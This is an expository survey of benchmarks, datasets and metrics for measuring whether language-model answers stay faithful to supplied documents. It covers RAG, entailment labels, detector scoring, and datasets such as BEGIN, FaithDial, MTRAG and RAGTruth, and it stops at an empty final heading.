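# Benchmarks and detectors for faithfulness to supplied documents

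## What it means for an answer to be faithful to supplied documents

People often give a language model a document to work from, such as a contract to summarise, search results to answer from, or a help-centre article that should settle a customer's question. The answer is faithful if the document supports every claim in the answer that needs support. Models add or garble details often enough that researchers have built labelled datasets, automatic checkers and public rankings to measure the problem. In this literature, the supplied text is called the context (or the source, evidence or grounding document), and content that the context contradicts or doesn't support is called a hallucination.

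Models now get much of their context through search. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a retriever searches a collection for passages relevant to the request, and the model writes an answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their version split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and passed the best few to a text generator. RAG gives a model access to information it didn't learn in training, such as a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), who give these examples in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call RAG the default way to reach such information. In newer "agentic" systems, the model decides when to search and what for, but it still has to write an answer from the results. The model also retains what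 it learned in training, its parametric knowledge, which causes many faithfulness problems.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness compares an answer with its context. Factuality compares it with the world. Suppose a visitor centre's leaflet reads: "The Golden Gate Bridge links San Francisco to Marin County. It opened in 1973." The bridge really opened in 1937; someone swapped two digits. A model answering from this leaflet could produce any of these claims:

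| Claim in the answer | Does the leaflet support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge links San Francisco to Marin County. | Yes | Yes |
| The bridge opened in 1973. | Yes | No |
| It is a suspension bridge. | No | Yes |
| It is the longest bridge in the world. | No | No |

An answer built from the top two rows is perfectly faithful and gets the opening year wrong. The suspension bridge is the awkward case. It misleads nobody, yet a reader who goes looking for it in the leaflet will not find it, so by the strict standard it is a hallucination. The model could also quietly correct the leaflet and answer 1937, which would be true and unfaithful. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, have a starker version: a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, the user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. (What a model ought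 to do with a context that is wrong is a harder question, and a separate one.)

Real models can also rank very differently on faithfulness and factual knowledge. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on answering from a supplied document and on answering factual questions from memory. OpenAI's o3 came fourth from memory and fourteenth on grounding in the document. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came ninth from memory and second, in a near tie, on grounding. Both models are now old, and the two tests use different questions, so the gap between a model's two percentages means little. The change in rank order is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that knowing facts and staying faithful to a document are different skills.

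The paper that named RAG gave an early hint of this. When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, the system of Lewis and colleagues still got 11.8% of questions right on Natural Questions, a set of search queries. The model probably remembered some of those answers. It may have pieced together others from clues in the passages, in which case the passages arguably did support them. The figure alone can't separate the two.

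A faithfulness check also cannot show whether an answer depended on the supplied documents. A claim passes if the documents support it, even if the model had already learned it in training. Tang and colleagues note that a citation may only supply a source for something the model had already learned. To test whether the answer depended on the evidence, an experimenter has to remove the evidence, or replace it with something contradictory, and see whether the answer changes.

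The terminology is inconsistent. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of automatic checkers, uses "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" interchangeably. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats faithfulness as one of two kinds of factuality. Bang and colleagues want to keep hallucination and factuality separate, but they count anything inconsistent with the context or the model's training data as hallucination. An outdated answer that matches the training data is therefore false but not a hallucination. Readers can't interpret a "factuality" or "hallucination" score without knowing what the testers compared the answers with.

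### Contradicted and baseless claims

An answer can conflict with its context or go beyond it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, illustrate both with a customer who asks about the rules of a free trial. The context has four sentences. Only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension; only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity before activation; the trial lasts 14 days; eligible users may request one extension of seven days. The model's answer contains five claims:

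| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users. | Contradicted | Only new users are eligible. |
| Verification is not required. | Contradicted | Users must verify before activation. |
| The free trial lasts 14 days. | Entailed | The context has this outright. |
| Verified new users can get one 7-day extension of the trial. | Entailed | It follows from three of the sentences read together. |
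| The trial includes priority email support. | Baseless | Nothing in the context concerns support. |

The labels come from research on entailment, also called natural language inference. A text entails a claim when a reader who accepts the text must accept the claim. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, write this as D ⊨ s, for a document D and a sentence s. The sentence contradicts the document when the document entails the sentence's negation (D ⊨ ¬s). If neither holds, the sentence is neutral, which is roughly what "baseless" means. In practice, human and language-model judges tend to use a looser, everyday standard, counting a claim as entailed if a reader of the text would think it very probably right.

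A claim that the documents don't support may still be true, and some tools count only contradictions as errors. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a question-answering system with one such tool, DeepEval, which defined faithfulness as the absence of claims that contradict the retrieved passages. The system scored between 0.893 and 0.902, depending on how it retrieved the passages. Without any passages, its score rose to 0.978 because there was nothing to contradict. If the tool had required support for each claim, the same answers would have scored close to zero.

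Many papers call contradicted claims intrinsic hallucinations and baseless ones extrinsic. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew that distinction for summaries in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, but they sorted errors by where the material came from: an intrinsic hallucination misuses material in the document, and an extrinsic one brings in material from elsewhere. The two definitions usually agree, but not always. One of the paper's intrinsic examples is a summary that calls the politician Zac Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate". The article neither confirms nor contradicts this, so an entailment test might well classify it as baseless. Bang and colleagues have since redefined "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the training data, so readers need to check how each paper defines the word.

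### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a standard that human labellers can apply more easily than formal entailment, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A claim s meets the standard for a passage P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s".

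The standard's running example is a conversation about George Harrison. A Wikipedia passage gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, November 1968. A user asks how old he was when it came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". That answer can't be checked on its own because it doesn't specify who "he" is or when he was 25. The standard therefore uses the earlier turns of the conversation to expand it into the standalone claim that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The passage doesn't state his age, but it can be calculated from the two dates, so the claim passes.

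Annotators apply the standard in two steps. They first read the answer without the source and judge whether they can understand all of it. Then they read the source and judge whether it supports all of the information in the answer. Annotators don't see the source at first because readers who can see it will use it to make sense of an unclear answer. An answer fails if any part of it is unsupported, if its wording is misleading, or if it omits important context. Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality to a separate measurement, so an accurate report of a bad source passes.

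The weak point is the reliance on a generic hearer, who doesn't exist, as Rashkin and colleagues concede. In their example, a passage gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the answer gives 558 minutes for the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is right, but the hearer also has to know that those three films are the trilogy. Ding and colleagues found a similar case, in which an article describes the golfer Jack Nicklaus wearing "a green jacket" and a model's summary says he won the Masters Tournament. Golf fans know that the winner gets a green jacket, so they would read this as a paraphrase, but to other readers it looks invented.

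Their remedy is an extra label, Out-Dependent, for a sentence that the document entails only together with outside knowledge E (D ⊭ s, but E ∪ D ⊨ s). Averaged over the models, about 9% of the sentences in their collection of model-written summaries received this label, while about 6% of the sentences by GPT-5, then a leading model, were hallucinations. How a benchmark treats common knowledge could therefore change a good model's score as much as the model's hallucinations do.

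Some sentences need no support. Ding and colleagues set aside sentences that convey no fact, such as an offer to tell the user more, and *TRUE* excludes opinions and chit-chat.

### Why anyone would want strict faithfulness

Maynez and colleagues argued that hallucinations in a summary are acceptable if they improve it and it stays factual, given the document and relevant background knowledge. A good sports report, for example, draws on an understanding of the game. Their data gives the argument some support. They had annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. By the strict standard, which penalises even true additions, 76.9% of the sentences that the BBC's own journalists wrote contained a hallucination. The journalists wrote these sentences as introductions to the articles, often including true details that the rest of the text lacked. The models of the day had learned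 to add details too, but lacked the knowledge to get them right. They hallucinated in more than 70% of summaries, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false.

That rate is from 2020. The 6% for GPT-5 comes from different articles and a different prompt, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is plainly large. Models also know much more now, and presumably more of what they add is right. If strictness is still worth having, the reason can't just be that additions are usually wrong.

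The better reason to hold an answer to its documents is that someone may need to check it. Yu and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. That differs between plans and changes over time, so what a model learned in training is a poor guide, and the company's current documents are the authoritative record. If every claim has to trace back to those documents, an auditor can verify the answer by reading them alone. The same applies to private files that no model saw in training, where a confident addition can only be a guess. The prompts in FACTS Grounding, a benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues, instruct the model to answer only from the document. Outside knowledge counts against the model even where it conflicts with the document.

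*TRUE* adds a reason based on measurement. Whether a claim follows from a given text is a better-defined question than whether it is true, because a verdict on truth depends on what the judge knows, values and believes. The golf example shows that the better-defined question still has borderline cases. For a reader who wants a good summary of the news, there are still good reasons to accept the view of Maynez and colleagues.

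### The parts of a test

Any test of faithfulness gives a model a context and usually a request, though a summarisation test can omit the request. The model writes a response. A person or a program labels the response, or pieces of it, and a formula turns the labels into a score.

How faithful an answer is judged to be depends on the unit that gets the label, which can be the whole response, a sentence, a claim (a single statement that can stand alone) or a span (a marked stretch of words). HaluEval, a dataset of ChatGPT's output, labels whole responses; Ding and colleagues label sentences; and RAGTruth, a widely used dataset, marks individual words. The free-trial answer is unfaithful when labelled as a whole response but two-fifths faithful when labelled by claim, and a span label would show a reader which words to distrust.

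Scores look worse when a benchmark grades whole responses instead of single claims. If 98% of a model's claims are faithful and errors are independent, only about 67% of its 20-claim responses are free of error (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). Two benchmarks that grade different units can therefore both correctly report very different hallucination rates for the same model.

"Hallucination benchmark" can also mean two different things. One is a test of models that write, in which the testers fix the contexts and requests, let each model respond, and label the new responses, so the score measures the model that wrote them. FACTS Grounding works this way, with 1,719 prompts, each including a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three language models judge the responses, and a model's basic score is the share of its responses found fully grounded, averaged over the three judges. A response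 that avoids the request also fails, because a vague enough answer is nearly always faithful.

A test of detectors, or meta-evaluation, also uses a fixed set of responses. Each response already has a label, usually from people, and a detector's score measures how well its verdicts match those labels. *TRUE* did this with 11 existing datasets, converting their labels to yes or no, and *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a similar collection, LLM-AggreFact, for checking model output against documents.

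Benchmarks that rank models on faithfulness usually rely on a detector to label the responses, because few teams can pay people to read every response from every new model. The detector's mistakes affect the ranking, so the detector has to be tested too. Jacovi and colleagues therefore tried seven prompts on each model they used as a detector, compared the results with human labels for 402 responses, and chose one prompt for each model.

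### Scores for a detector

Take 100 responses, of which 20 are unfaithful. A detector flags 25, and 15 of the flags are right.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Faithful | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of unfaithful responses that the detector flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 67%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's accuracy on the unfaithful responses (75%) and on the faithful ones (70 of 80, or 87.5%), which comes to 81%.

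Plain accuracy here is 85%, but a detector that never flagged anything would get 80%, so accuracy is a poor guide. The same problem occurs with real judges. With one of the prompts that Jacovi and colleagues tried, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reached 84.7% accuracy while accepting 93.5% of the ungrounded responses as grounded. Its balanced accuracy works out to about 53%, and guessing would get 50%.

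A detector can also get a misleadingly high F1 by flagging nearly everything. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) tested detectors that need little compute on a set of summaries, about half of them unfaithful. BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in wording and meaning, had the best F1, 65.8%. It flagged nearly every summary, with a recall of 99.1% and a precision of 49.2%. Flagging all of them would have given a slightly higher F1, about 67%.

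Precision and F1 also depend on how common errors are in the test set. If the detector from the table checks 800 responses, of which only 40 are unfaithful, and is as accurate on each kind as before, it catches 30 of the 40 and wrongly flags 95 of the other 760. Precision falls from 60% to 24% and F1 from 67% to 36%, while balanced accuracy stays at 81%. Real test sets vary even more. The share of faithful texts in the TRUE datasets ranges from 10.2% to 81.6%, so F1 scores from different datasets are barely comparable.

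Most detectors output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a response is flagged. A lower threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. To avoid choosing a threshold, many papers report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen unfaithful response gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen faithful one. BERTScore's AUC on those summaries was 0.469, slightly below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

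## Datasets of conversation grounded in documents

A summary consists almost entirely of claims about its document, so a checker can hold every sentence to one standard. Conversational replies mix such claims with sentences that need no source. A museum's chatbot, asked about a painter, might reply with a greeting, a date, a remark that the painting is lovely and a question about what to see next, and only the date needs a source. A checker that requires support for the whole reply will fail most friendly replies, while a lenient one may miss an invented fact among the small talk. Dataset builders have made different choices about which parts of a reply need support, and the headline percentages they report depend on those choices.

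### Wizard of Wikipedia and its audit

Dinan and colleagues released the most influential early dataset, Wizard of Wikipedia, in 2018. In each conversation, two crowdworkers chat about a topic. The "apprentice" wants to learn about it, and the "wizard" sees Wikipedia passages at each turn, picks a sentence or two and uses them to write a reply. Developers then trained models to play the wizard by imitating the human replies, which served as "gold" answers.

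Many gold replies went well beyond the passage. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, had two linguists label 200 of them, who found 19.7% hallucinated throughout and another 42.3% in part, or 62% in total. Crowdworkers who labelled 4,000 replies put the total at 74.4%. Two similar datasets had comparable totals, with 66.5% for CMU-DoG, which consists of chats about films, and 63.9% for TopicalChat, which covers many subjects.

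These totals depend on a strict definition of hallucination which, unlike the one in *TRUE*, includes opinions, feelings and personal experiences. Such personal content made up 50.9% of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia, though the wizards also added many unsupported facts. A human wizard who says she loves surfing hasn't misinformed anyone, but a model trained to imitate her will also claim to love surfing.

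The models did worse than the replies they were trained on. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, hallucinated in 81.2% of its replies after training on Wizard of Wikipedia. CTRL, which uses control tokens to steer it towards objective, supported wording, hallucinated in 36.0%. However, the linguists called 42.0% of CTRL's replies "uncooperative", compared with 8.5% of the gold replies. These replies were true to the passage but didn't fit the conversation, mostly because CTRL had copied large chunks of the passage.

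Although all of these models are long obsolete, the problem with the gold answers still matters, because any benchmark that scores a model by its similarity to those answers will reward unsupported additions.

### BEGIN

Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, built BEGIN to test automatic metrics for this kind of conversation. They trained four models, including GPT-2 and a version of CTRL, on each of the three datasets above, and collected about 12,000 of the models' replies. Three annotators read each reply with its passage and the previous turn, and chose a label:

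| Label | Meaning | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fully attributable | The passage supports all the information. | 23.5% |
| Not attributable | At least some of the information lacks support. | 70.1% |
| Generic | The reply is too vague to convey anything new. | 6.4% |

The generic label is for replies such as "I don't know about that". A metric that penalised these replies as heavily as invented facts would favour models that bluff. Opinions and personal stories still count as not attributable, as do contradictions, unsupported additions and off-topic replies. The researchers tried to separate the last three in a pilot but found the boundaries too hard to define.

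The metrics of the time did poorly at distinguishing attributable replies from others. Some compared the wording of the reply with that of the passage, and others compared meaning. One, Q², generated questions from the reply and checked whether the passage gave the same answers. Attributable replies tended to score higher on all of the metrics, but the score ranges overlapped heavily, and several metrics scored generic replies below unattributable ones.

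Much of what these metrics measured was copying. On every one of them, unattributable replies that reused long stretches of the passage scored higher on average than attributable replies that paraphrased it. One reply in BEGIN says Pokémon was "created by Ringo Starr and directed by George Carlin". The passage names both men as narrators of *Thomas the Tank Engine*, so a metric that matches words would give the reply credit for their names. The metrics best separated the two kinds of reply on Wizard of Wikipedia, where passages average 27 words. On the other two datasets, where passages average more than 200 words, attributable and unattributable replies got nearly the same scores.

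The best entailment classifier scored 45.9% F1 on BEGIN, averaged over the three labels. Some of the other classifiers scored low partly because of how Dziri and colleagues converted their labels. The conversion treated "neutral" as "generic", but BEGIN's annotators would call a neutral claim not attributable, so a classifier that judged such a claim correctly was marked wrong. This mismatch can't explain the best classifier's score, because that classifier was trained on synthetic examples made for BEGIN's own labels.

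Gupta and colleagues published DialFact, a benchmark for fact-checking dialogue, in 2022. A system first decides whether a reply contains a checkable claim. It then looks for evidence in Wikipedia and labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

### FaithDial

*FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) edits Wizard of Wikipedia, aiming to make the wizard's replies faithful to the supplied passage. Crowdworkers replaced unsupported content in those replies with a paraphrase of the passage, and added substance to generic replies. If the passage didn't answer a question, the wizard had to say it didn't know and then offer something relevant from the passage. The workers rewrote 84.7% of the wizard's replies and, to keep the conversations coherent, 28.1% of the other speaker's. The edited dataset has 5,649 conversations and 50,761 utterances. In a check of 500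 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% of the wizard's replies in the original dataset.

Before editing, the workers gave each reply two labels. The first comes from an expanded version of BEGIN's scheme, whose categories are entailment, hallucination, partial hallucination, generic and uncooperative. The second is a speech act, such as disclosure (personal content), edification (objective information), question or acknowledgement.

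In one conversation, a user who is terrified of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The passage defines surfing as riding the face of a moving wave, usually towards the shore. The original reply breaks down like this:

| Part of the reply | Speech act | Does the passage support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "I absolutely love to surf" | Disclosure | No |
| "riding on the forward face of a moving wave" | Edification | Yes |
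| "so exhilarating" | Disclosure | No |
| "Are there a lot of sharks near you?" | Question | It needs no support |

FaithDial's annotators labelled the reply as a whole both a partial hallucination and a disclosure. Under BEGIN's three labels, the reply is not attributable, and the part about the wave does not change that.

In the edited version, the wizard explains that it is a bot and can't surf, sympathises about the sharks and describes what a surfer does. FaithDial treats this as an exemplary answer, but its formal definition requires the passage to entail the utterance, and no Wikipedia passage on surfing entails that the speaker is a bot. A strict BEGIN annotator might well reject the answer. The editors evidently allowed sympathy and honest remarks about the speaker, which is sensible but not covered by the definition.

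Human raters found hallucinations in 55.8% of replies from T5, another small model of the time, when it was trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, and in 23.2% when it was trained on FaithDial's edited conversations. Adding a training objective that contrasts faithful and hallucinated replies lowered the rate to 19.9%. That model also responded properly to 83.2% of 200 questions that the passage couldn't answer, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia.

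FaithDial's own detector, a classifier trained on the same annotations, showed a far larger improvement than human raters did. It measured hallucination rates of 4.3% and 1.4% for the two FaithDial-trained models, while the raters found rates of 23.2% and 19.9%.

### Does strict faithfulness make conversation dull?

An assistant that may only restate its passage could be dull to talk to, since people in conversation also share opinions and change the subject. CTRL's copied-out replies suggest that this is a real problem. In *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024) demonstrated a trade-off between support from the passage and fit with the conversation by deleting words from the input of a T5 model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. When they deleted parts of the conversation, the model's replies scored higher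 for support and lower for fit. Deleting parts of the passage had the opposite effect. They also point out that a system can maximise the support score by repeating the passage word for word.

The results from FaithDial suggest the opposite. Raters scored how engaging replies were from 1 to 4, and T5's average rose from 1.72 to 2.33 when it was trained on the edited data. The editors had shown that a supported reply can also ask a follow-up question or react to what the user just said, whereas nearly all faithful replies in the original dataset only stated facts.

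The raters scored engagement only for replies they had already judged faithful, so the averages leave out fabricated replies. FaithDial made faithful replies more engaging, but we can't tell from these figures whether users would prefer a faithful bot to one that invents hobbies such as surfing. Results on other datasets were mixed. On TopicalChat, the FaithDial-trained model hallucinated less than a model trained on TopicalChat itself (41.0% against 71.4%) but was less engaging (2.20 against 2.56). On CMU-DoG, it was both more faithful and more engaging.

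Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024), in *CHARP*, found a more serious problem. Models trained on FaithDial hardly use the conversation history. When they removed all of the history at test time, FaithDial's detector reported a hallucination rate of 0.0% instead of 0.3%. They then wrote 2,160 test items to probe this. In one, a user mentions a sister who bakes in France and later asks which other country might suit her. The passage gives the number of bakeries in France and in Germany. A FaithDial-trained model recited both figures, starting with France, which was faithful to the passage but did not answer the question.

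The detector couldn't detect this failure because it compares the reply only with the passage. It flagged 16.0% of the correct, human-written replies in CHARP as hallucinations, but only 0.4% of the replies from a system that human evaluators found poor. The dullness seems to come mostly from copying the passage and ignoring the conversation, and a faithfulness score used alone rewards both.

### Multi-turn RAG benchmarks

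The older datasets supply the right passage with each turn. A real assistant has to find it, and a follow-up such as "its address?" doesn't work as a search query until the system determines that "its" refers to Apple. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of such conversations, built at IBM. Annotators chatted with a live RAG system and corrected its choice of passages and its answer before asking the next question, changing the answer on 92% of turns.

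MTRAG has 110 conversations, averaging 7.7 turns, based on Wikipedia, government pages, technical documentation and a financial forum. In each of its 842 tasks, a model receives the conversation so far and has to write the next answer. A good answer may rely on earlier turns as well as the source passages, which is a wider context than BEGIN or FaithDial allows. The ten tasks in which the user only says something like "Hi" or "Thank you" don't count towards the scores. Its successor omits such messages because no suitable metric exists for them.

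Retrieval was much harder for later turns. The best of three retrievers returned 89% of the relevant passages in its top five results for opening questions, but only 47% for later ones, even after a language model had rewritten each question to stand alone. Answers to later questions were also worse, even when the models received the right passages.

Later questions might be harder. To separate difficulty from the effect of conversation, Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, took 750 questions that need several facts to answer and posed each one both all at once and as a series of clues over several turns. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the clues came gradually, and by 16.3% when the retriever received only the latest message. The study measured correctness rather than faithfulness, but it shows that conversation itself can make answers worse.

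MTRAG also can't show what happens when a model's own mistake stays in the conversation, because the annotators repaired the earlier turns. *HalluHard* (2026) comes closer, with 950 multi-turn conversations on law, research, medicine and coding. Its judge follows the model's citations and reads the sources. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both since superseded, hallucinated in roughly 30% of cases even with web search. However, the models found these sources themselves, and the benchmark is hard by design.

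*MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up to MTRAG, concentrates on difficult turns. It takes one task from each of 666 conversations and adds banking and telecoms websites to the original four sources. In 28% of the tasks, the question is wholly or partly unanswerable from the passages, and in 15% the user questions or misunderstands the previous answer. Other tasks are too vague to answer without asking the user for more detail.

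In the MTRAG tests, no model handled unanswerable questions well. In the later MTRAG-UN tests, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models and DeepSeek-V3 often answered that they didn't know. Nearly all the models still handled vague questions poorly, because they tended to guess what the user meant and answer that. On an automatic faithfulness score, the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, got 0.65 when given the right passages. The human-approved answers got only 0.85, so 1.0 isn't a realistic target. Scored against passages from a retriever, the human-approved answers dropped to 0.69, presumably because their writers had worked from different passages.

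SemEval-2026 Task 8, a public competition, used the same kind of material. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that won the track for answering from supplied passages, ahead of 25 other teams. Seven models answered each question, and a judge model picked the most faithful answer. The team also noticed that all 97 unanswerable questions came with no passages, a flaw that let their system get full marks on those questions by returning a fixed refusal whenever no passages were supplied. In practice, a retriever nearly always returns something, and the hard part is recognising when it doesn't help.

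On the vague questions, the winning system scored slightly below the best of its seven models (0.367 against 0.381). Bondarenko and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which sometimes preferred a confident answer to a request for clarification.

The human ratings in MTRAG are the best evidence so far on whether a faithful assistant has to be dull. On a scale of 1 to 4, GPT-4o's answers scored 4.0 for naturalness and 3.5 for faithfulness, while answers that annotators had repaired scored 4.0 and 3.8. The users in MTRAG wanted information, and people who just want to chat may feel differently.

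## RAGTruth: marking the unsupported words in retrieval-augmented answers

BEGIN and FaithDial label each conversational reply as a whole, so someone told that a reply is partly hallucinated still has to find the bad part, which is tedious when the reply is long and mostly right. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had people mark the exact words that the context contradicts or doesn't support. They first posted the corpus in January 2024, and researchers still use it heavily. For *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) pooled the six datasets they knew of with human-marked spans, and about 41% of the examples came from RAGTruth.

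### Building the corpus

RAGTruth has 2,965 inputs across three tasks. For question answering, Niu and colleagues took 989 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, and kept three retrieved passages for each. They chose only questions about daily life to make the annotators' job easier. They instructed the model to answer strictly from the passages, or to reply that it couldn't answer if the passages lacked the necessary information.

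For data-to-text writing, the model received the Yelp record of a restaurant or nightlife venue, which has named fields such as parking, reservations, Wi-Fi and music, along with up to three customer reviews. From these it had to write an objective overview of 100 to 200 words without making anything up. There are 1,033 of these inputs. The remaining 943 are news articles to summarise, 628 from CNN/Daily Mail, a standard research collection, and 315 from more recent news. The summarisation prompt set a word limit but didn't include an instruction to use only information from the article.

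Six models from 2023 each wrote one response to every input, for a total of 17,790. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and Meta's Llama-2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

RAGTruth contains errors that models made without being asked to. Some other datasets contain errors that models were prompted to produce, which are much easier to detect. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on both kinds of data. The detectors reached 99.6% F1 on HaluEval, whose errors were prompted, but only 66–69% on RAGTruth and another dataset of naturally occurring errors.

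The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field and earned $25 an hour. Two of them independently labelled each response, on a page that showed the context and all six responses. They agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans, and a third person reviewed cases where they differed considerably. The agreement on responses is well above chance, since two people who each flagged 43% of responses at random would agree on about 51% of them. The agreement on spans is harder to interpret because Niu and colleagues don't explain how closely two spans had to match to count as agreement. Later re-annotations have disputed some of the labels.

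### The four labels

Annotators labelled each span as either a conflict with the context or baseless information, and as either evident or subtle. An evident conflict is easy to verify, such as a wrong number or a misspelled name. A subtle conflict shifts the meaning, often by swapping in a word with different implications. Evident baseless information is a fabricated detail, while the subtle kind is an inference, sentiment or common assumption that goes beyond the context. These examples come from the corpus:

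| Label | What the context has | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | About 500 injured people went to Kathmandu, most of them by road. | The team airlifted 500 injured people. |
| Subtle conflict | The restaurant is crowded all the time. | The restaurant is in a crowded area. |
| Evident baseless information | The restaurant offers takeout. | It offers takeout and delivery. |
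| Subtle baseless information | Stir in onions. | Stir in cooked onions. |

In the paper's main example, a user asks how to prepare for an ultrasound. According to one passage, a 3D ultrasound should be done between 20 and 32 weeks to get good pictures, and the best pictures are between 24 and 30 weeks. The model's response includes advice to book "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", which wrongly uses the range for good pictures. The annotators marked that whole phrase as an evident conflict.

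Both numbers are in the passage, so a checker that matched words would probably miss this error. It's also debatable how evident the conflict is, since the passage calls 20 to 32 weeks the best time for good pictures. In another example, a reviewer praises a restaurant's "amazing happy hour", and the model writes that it runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. The annotators called this subtle, though invented times seem like the kind of fabricated detail that the evident label is for. The distinction between evident and subtle is unclear, so I would trust results that depend on it less than results that depend on the distinction between conflicts and baseless content.

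### True additions and empty fields

RAGTruth uses the strict standard, which penalises even true additions. But Niu and colleagues recognised that some users would want a looser standard, so the annotators also marked unsupported content that may be true as "implicit_true". Examples include a local officer's name that isn't in the article and a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards.

This mark applies to 1,928 of the 14,289 spans, or 13.5%. The share is 29% in question answering, compared with 10% in the Yelp overviews and 8% in the summaries. A looser standard would therefore change the question-answering results most. Researchers can report results both ways, as *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (2026) does by counting these spans as errors in its main analysis and removing them in a second one.

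The other mark, "due_to_null", covers statements based on empty fields in the Yelp records, which have the value "null". Models often interpreted null as "no" and wrote, for instance, that a restaurant had no outdoor seating. Since the records normally use "False" or "No" for a real negative, the annotators treated null as unknown and labelled such statements as evident baseless information.

That choice accounts for 17.7% of the spans in the Yelp overviews, and for 59% of GPT-4's. It also affects how the two OpenAI models compare. GPT-4 had at least one marked span in slightly more of its overviews than GPT-3.5 did (28% against 26%), but without the null cases, GPT-4 has 145 spans left and GPT-3.5 has 315. GPT-4's reading was a mistake by the dataset's convention, but an understandable one, because the prompt for writing the overviews didn't explain what null meant, though the prompt for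 detecting errors in them did.

### How often the models hallucinated

Annotators marked at least one span in 43.1% of the responses. The rate was 27.6% for summaries of recent news, 29.1% for question answering, 30.9% for summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles and 68.6% for the Yelp overviews. The table gives the share of each model's responses with a marked span, worked out from the published counts:

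| Model | Questions | Yelp overviews | News summaries | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4% | 28% | 8% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 8% | 26% | 6% | 14% |
| Llama-2-70B | 32% | 84% | 22% | 47% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40% | 95% | 31% | 57% |
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 86% | 46% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 93% | 65% | 66% |

(The paper lists 48 flawed answers to questions for GPT-4, but its totals only add up with 42, so the table uses 42.)

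The gap between OpenAI's models and the others is large. Among the Llama-2 models, the larger ones did better on questions and summaries, but the 13B model did worst on the Yelp overviews. Niu and colleagues attribute many of the errors in the overviews to inconsistent handling of structured data, especially times and attributes. The overviews contain 65% of all the marked spans, so an average over the whole corpus mostly reflects how well models do on that task.

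Baseless content was much more common than conflicts, especially in question answering. A detector that only looks for contradictions would miss most of the errors in this corpus.

Models didn't hallucinate more about recent news, which they can't have seen in training, than about CNN/Daily Mail articles, possibly because the recent articles were shorter, averaging 369 words against 648. When Niu and colleagues split the articles into three groups by length, the average number of marked spans per summary was 0.29 for the shortest group, 0.36 for the middle group and 0.44 for the longest. In the other two tasks, context length made almost no difference, though few of those contexts were long.

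Longer responses also tended to have more marked spans, partly because they have more room for errors. Hallucinations were more common towards the end of answers and summaries, but the Yelp overviews had relatively more of them in the first half, where models tended to describe the attributes of the business.

### Scoring a detector character by character

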